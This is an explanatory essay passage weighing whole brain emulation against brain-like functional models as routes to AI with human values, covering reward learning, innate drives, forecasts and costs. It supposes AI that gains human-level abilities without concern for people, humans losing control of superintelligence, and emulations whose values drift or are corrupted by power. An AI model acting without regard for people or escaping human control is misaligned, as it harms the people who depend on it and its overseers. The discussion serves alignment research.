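Hybrids can also work at the level of neurons if the data exist. *Deep-learning-assisted simulation of a cortical circuit* (Ito, Haufler and colleagues, 2026) presents a model of the mouse's primary visual cortex with about 67,000 neurons. The model combines electron-microscope maps with measurements of synapses and recordings of activity. It can be trained in about ten hours on a single GPU while keeping to the biological constraints. This brings a trained model much closer to a neural emulation. However, a model that pools several kinds of experiment describes a typical mouse rather than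 a particular one, and no comparable map exists for a whole human brain.

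## Which approach is the better route to AI with human-like values?

Training a brain-like model on tasks gives it abilities but does not ensure that it uses them well. Researchers in AI alignment try to make AI pursue goals that people would accept, and some supporters of each approach hope that copying the brain would help. The argument for emulation is stronger in principle, because an accurate copy of a person would have that person's values. But AI with the full range of human abilities will probably arrive before any emulation, and research towards emulation might make such AI arrive sooner. A functional model needs no scan of anyone's brain, but its builders would have to give it human motives, and nobody knows in detail how the brain produces them.

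### Does the brain's layout include its values?

Yamakawa made the case for functional models in *Understanding Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2017 interview with the Future of Life Institute. Yamakawa said that following the brain's architecture would make it easier to build AI that behaves as people do and shares their "sense of values". In this view, people would also find it comparatively easy to communicate with such an AI, even if it became more intelligent than they are.

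Yamakawa has since proposed a different role for brain-like AI. A 2024 paper in Japanese, *超知能と人類の架け橋としてのヒト脳型AI* ("Human-brain-type AI as a bridge between superintelligence and humanity"), starts from the possibility that people will lose control of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than they are. It recommends "mutual alignment", in which humans and superintelligence recognise each other's dignity and adjust to each other. An AI modelled on the human brain might think like a person at close to the speed of a superintelligence, so it could help the two sides trust each other. The superintelligence would not need human values, but the brain-like AI presumably would, so the plan still relies on something like the 2017 claim.

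In *Proposing a Vision for the "Necessary Alliance for Intelligence Advancement"* (2025), Yamakawa suggests that advanced AI might converge on benevolent values under certain conditions. If that were true of AI in general, a brain-like design would matter less.

The 2017 claim has a gap, because a brain's layout determines which parts exchange signals but not what the brain finds rewarding. In a reinforcement-learning model of the basal ganglia, the value V of an action changes after each attempt:

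V → V + α(r − V)

Here r is the reward and α sets the speed of learning. Suppose two copies of a model can either share food or keep it. In the first copy, sharing gives a reward of 1 and keeping gives 0. In the second, the rewards are reversed. If α is 0.2 and both actions start with a value of 0, ten attempts at each raise the value of the rewarded action to 0.89 and leave the other at 0. The first copy learns to share food and the second to keep it, although they have the same regions and connections.

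A model with human motives would therefore need the systems that generate rewards. Steven Byrnes describes them in the discussion below a 2026 essay, *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*. He thinks the cortex runs one fairly uniform learning algorithm, while innate drives come from a separate "Steering Subsystem", which includes parts of the hypothalamus. It consists of a few thousand small groups of neurons, each with its own function, such as tracking loneliness. Byrnes says researchers characterise about ten groups a year. At that rate, 3,000 groups would take 300 years.

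The Whole Brain Architecture method works at a fine enough scale to represent such groups. But its representative prototype contains only systems that learn, so the designers still have to decide what to reward. If they choose badly, the AI could have human-like abilities without concern for people. On the Future of Life Institute's podcast, Byrnes said that developers of brain-like AI must shape its motives so that it is not "like a callous sociopath".

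Innate drives are only part of human values. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes a proposal that divides values into those people share with other mammals, those that human cognition contributes, and those produced by social and cultural evolution. The last part must be large, since people with the same brain layout have both defended slavery and condemned it. But nobody can say what percentage of a person's values comes from upbringing, partly because upbringing works through the drives. For example, a child may be born wanting approval, but the people around the child decide what to approve of. To develop human-like values, a functional model would need both the innate drives and something like a childhood.

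An AI with human-like values might also need a body. Kuniyoshi argues in *From Embodiment To Super-Embodiment* (2025) that AI could come to share human values and morals if it had counterparts to people's internal organs and metabolism as well as their social interactions. People who have been paralysed since birth grow up with ordinary human values, so normal movement is evidently not essential. But they do have hormones, hunger and families, so their case doesn't show that an AI could do without those.

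Reproducing human values successfully would create another problem, because human drives include jealousy and a desire for status. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* points out that the right values for an AI may differ from human ones, and recommends learning from the brain's reward systems without duplicating them exactly.

### Copying a person who already has the values

With emulation, no one would have to specify any of this. If a woman keeps her promises because of her drives, her upbringing and forty years of experience, an accurate copy of her brain would keep promises too, even if no one understood why. Zanichelli and colleagues list easier alignment among the reasons people give for pursuing emulation. It was also Schons's original motive, but he is now less certain about it because AI is developing so quickly.

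The 2023 dialogue *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?* discusses a plan by David Dalrymple, known as davidad, to emulate people and run them faster than real time. Emulated alignment researchers could then get more done before dangerous AI arrived. Dalrymple prefers this to training a network to imitate brain activity, because the network might behave differently from the brain in situations it wasn't trained on. An emulation would be built from measurements of what causes the original person's behaviour. Anders Sandberg, another participant, adds that people know roughly how human minds go wrong. He suspects many people will still worry about getting a "humanish" system, which looks human but works differently inside. But he thinks copying the brain's structure makes a truly human-like system more likely, and that researchers could settle the question by testing whether the copy's responses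 have the same kinds of causes as those of a living brain.

Even a perfect copy of a person's brain would share that person's values only at first. Its life would be unlike anyone else's, particularly if it ran at high speed, made copies of itself or changed its own code. The net-harm essay accepts that such a being could damage its values by accident or be corrupted by power. One reader adds that enhanced emulations would create extreme inequality, and that unequal societies have rarely treated their weaker members well.

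A 2026 memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, raises a related objection to enhancement. Small chemical changes can alter someone's personality, and making a person much more intelligent would be a far larger change. The effects would probably be harder to interpret than those of changing an AI whose architecture engineers had designed. The memo also gives a reason to doubt that people are more trustworthy than AI systems, which is that developers can inspect and test AI systems much more thoroughly than people.

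The essay's reply is that careful safeguards might make enhancement worth the risk, given how dangerous other AI is likely to be. A more cautious option is to run the copy unchanged at normal speed. That would remove many of the dangers, but also most of the copy's advantages over the living person.

Some people hope to get useful work from copies that stay accurate only briefly before errors or missing learning rules make them drift. Many short-lived copies could split up a problem and pass on written notes. In the discussion of the essay, its author is very sceptical that copies lasting two minutes could solve a problem as hard as AI safety, finds five to ten hours "plausible-ish", and thinks a month would probably be enough. These are guesses, but they suggest why learning matters, since a researcher who forgets everything after a few minutes cannot master a difficult subject, even with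 good values.

### Abilities without the values

An unfinished emulation might have some of a person's abilities without their values. Nick Bostrom, co-author of the 2008 roadmap, warned in *Superintelligence* (2014) that work on emulation might first produce neuromorphic AI, which borrows methods from the brain without copying a whole person.

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* develops this concern. It uses the term "partial brain emulation" for anything that captures some of what makes human brains powerful, even an accurate long-term model of a single neuron. The argument has four steps:

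1. Some parts and processes of the brain are much harder to copy than others, so researchers will be able to copy some of them long before they can copy a person.
2. It takes less to make a system capable than to make it humane. Engineers can easily measure whether a system is useful, but not whether it is good.
3. AI developers are well equipped to exploit partial results, because they can add other components, enlarge the system and train it.
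4. Research towards emulation is therefore harmful until it is almost complete. Solving anywhere between 5% and 95% of the problems would be bad, and most projects that made progress would end up in that range.

A team might emulate a mouse only to test its methods. Someone else could then make the emulated cortex many times larger and train it for other purposes. Even if the first team had been careful, its work would have contributed to an AI with no human values.

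Machine learning could cause the same problem within an emulation project. If researchers don't know how a type of neuron learns, they might train an artificial substitute until the whole system performs well. The result could behave like a human for 30 seconds and then become steadily less human as the substitute learned differently from the neurons it replaced. Each gap a team fills this way gives it less reason to expect the copy to have the original's values.

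The essay rejects two ways to avoid this problem. A secret project would need to prevent leaks for years while employing many specialists. A project could also leave out the brain's slow learning processes, which may be the most dangerous part to reveal, but the essay predicts that the resulting copy would be about as useful as existing language models.

One reader objects that AI companies are making rapid progress anyway, so a little help from neuroscience would hardly matter. The author replies that emulations could rescue humanity from AI only if they could do something important that AI cannot, and that a project close to achieving an emulation would already have put that ability into a computer, where AI developers could copy it. This is a good reply to anyone who expects emulations to outthink AI. It is weaker against someone who wants an emulation only as an example of human values,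 which need not involve any ability that AI lacks.

The memo estimates the harm by guessing that neuroscience accounts for 3% of progress in AI and that $100 million would increase the relevant part of neuroscience by 7%. Multiplying the two gives 0.21%, so spending $100 million on emulation would bring advanced AI forward by about 0.8 days for each year left until it arrives. The memo's low and high estimates are 0.2 and 4 days. These figures are reassuring about an average grant, but the essay is about projects that come close to succeeding, and past averages are weak evidence about those.

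Byrnes mostly agrees with the essay about projects that aim for a complete emulation, but he wants an exception for mapping connections. Neuroscientists have already published tens of thousands of papers on the mouse cortex, so he expects a connectome to reveal little more about how the cortex learns. A map could be much more useful for studying the Steering Subsystem, because it could show which groups of neurons to study first. AI developers can build powerful systems without understanding human drives, so they have little reason to do this work themselves. The essay's author replies that a whole-brain map would also include the cortex, and doubts that research on drives alone would explain what values are.

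Partial results could also be useful in themselves. *Digital people could make AI safer* suggests that high-bandwidth links between brains and computers might arrive long before emulations and help with alignment.

### Would an emulation arrive in time?

Schons forecasts an emulation of a generic human brain, not a particular person's, by the late 2040s. The memo predicts artificial general intelligence (AGI) within 20 years, and probably within five to ten. If both forecasts are right, emulations will come too late to influence how AGI is built.

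AGI could then speed up emulation, but the memo still expects at least a year or so of physical work:

- Learning the rules by which neurons respond and change would take 3 to 12 months, because each batch of laboratory neurons needs 1 to 3 months to mature.
- Scanning and emulating a mouse, then checking the result, would take 2 to 4 months.
- Scanning a human brain would take another 2 to 4 months.

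These stages take 7 to 20 months if done one after another. A mistake could add months, and if a team discovered after the human scan that it had missed an important molecule, it could not scan the same brain again.

The emulation would also be expensive to run. The memo's central estimate is that it would need 20,000 H100s, a common AI processor, mainly to hold the state of every synapse in memory. At $2 an hour each, they would cost $40,000 an hour. The emulation could run at up to five times normal speed, so an hour of its thinking would cost between $8,000 and $40,000. That is 40 to 200 times the cost of a senior professional, at about $200 an hour. The same processors could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. Cheaper processors would narrow the gap with human wages, but they would also make AI models cheaper to run.

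In 2023, Dalrymple described a plan that might produce human emulations before 2040, given unlimited funding. He calculated that a brain enlarged 11 times in each direction would fill 1.9 cubic metres. Imaging it within ten years would take about 600,000 microscopes, at a total cost of $120 billion. If researchers could tell from a synapse's shape which receptors it contains, powerful X-ray machines could do the imaging for about $3 billion. *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* gives Sandberg's median estimate for the technology's arrival as 2064.

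| Forecast | Human emulation | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Dalrymple | Possibly before 2040 | Unlimited funding, and a way to measure or infer the proteins in neurons' membranes |
| Schons | Late 2040s, or 20 to 50 years later | Success with a small animal first, and a generic brain |
| Sandberg | 2064 (median) | Concerns when the technology is first available |
| The 2026 memo | A year or more after AGI | AI removes every delay except the physical ones, and money is plentiful |

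The forecasts differ mainly about money, how much chemistry a scan must capture, and what counts as an emulation. The questions prepared for the 2023 dialogue include the possibility that Dalrymple's emulation could not form new memories, whereas the memo's timetable includes the rules for learning. The memo's dates can be earlier than Dalrymple's. If AGI arrived in 2031, the memo's timetable would allow an emulation by about 2033, before Dalrymple's deadline. The memo's pessimism is about the order of events, because an emulation built with the help of AGI cannot provide the values for that AGI.

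An emulation might still help later, as a working example of human values for AI developers to study. According to the memo, this is unnecessary because language models have already learned a great deal about human values from text, and researchers can interview living people. Those are good sources of information, but an AI can describe human values accurately without acting on them. Studying how a brain turns values into actions might help with that problem.

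The memo sees the best case for emulation in a worldwide pause in AI development, during which researchers would have time to finish one. Suppose the pause has a constant chance h of collapsing each month and the emulation takes T months. Finishing Δ months sooner helps only if the pause would have collapsed in those last Δ months, which has a probability of roughly:

hΔe^(−hT)

The increase in the chance of finishing in time is largest when h is 1/T, where it equals Δ/(eT). By the memo's estimate, spending $100 million before AGI would shorten a 12-month project (T) by about 0.3 months (Δ). That would raise the chance by at most 0.9 percentage points. The essay's author doubts that emulation research belongs in such a pause, since it could reveal the algorithms that the pause was meant to keep out of use.

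Timing is also a problem for functional models that are meant to have human motives. Byrnes hopes for a basic human connectome by about 2040, or 2050 if money is short, and expects researchers to need years to interpret it. Engineers could copy the layout of the brain's regions much sooner, but they might wait almost as long for a map of the brain's drives as for an emulation.
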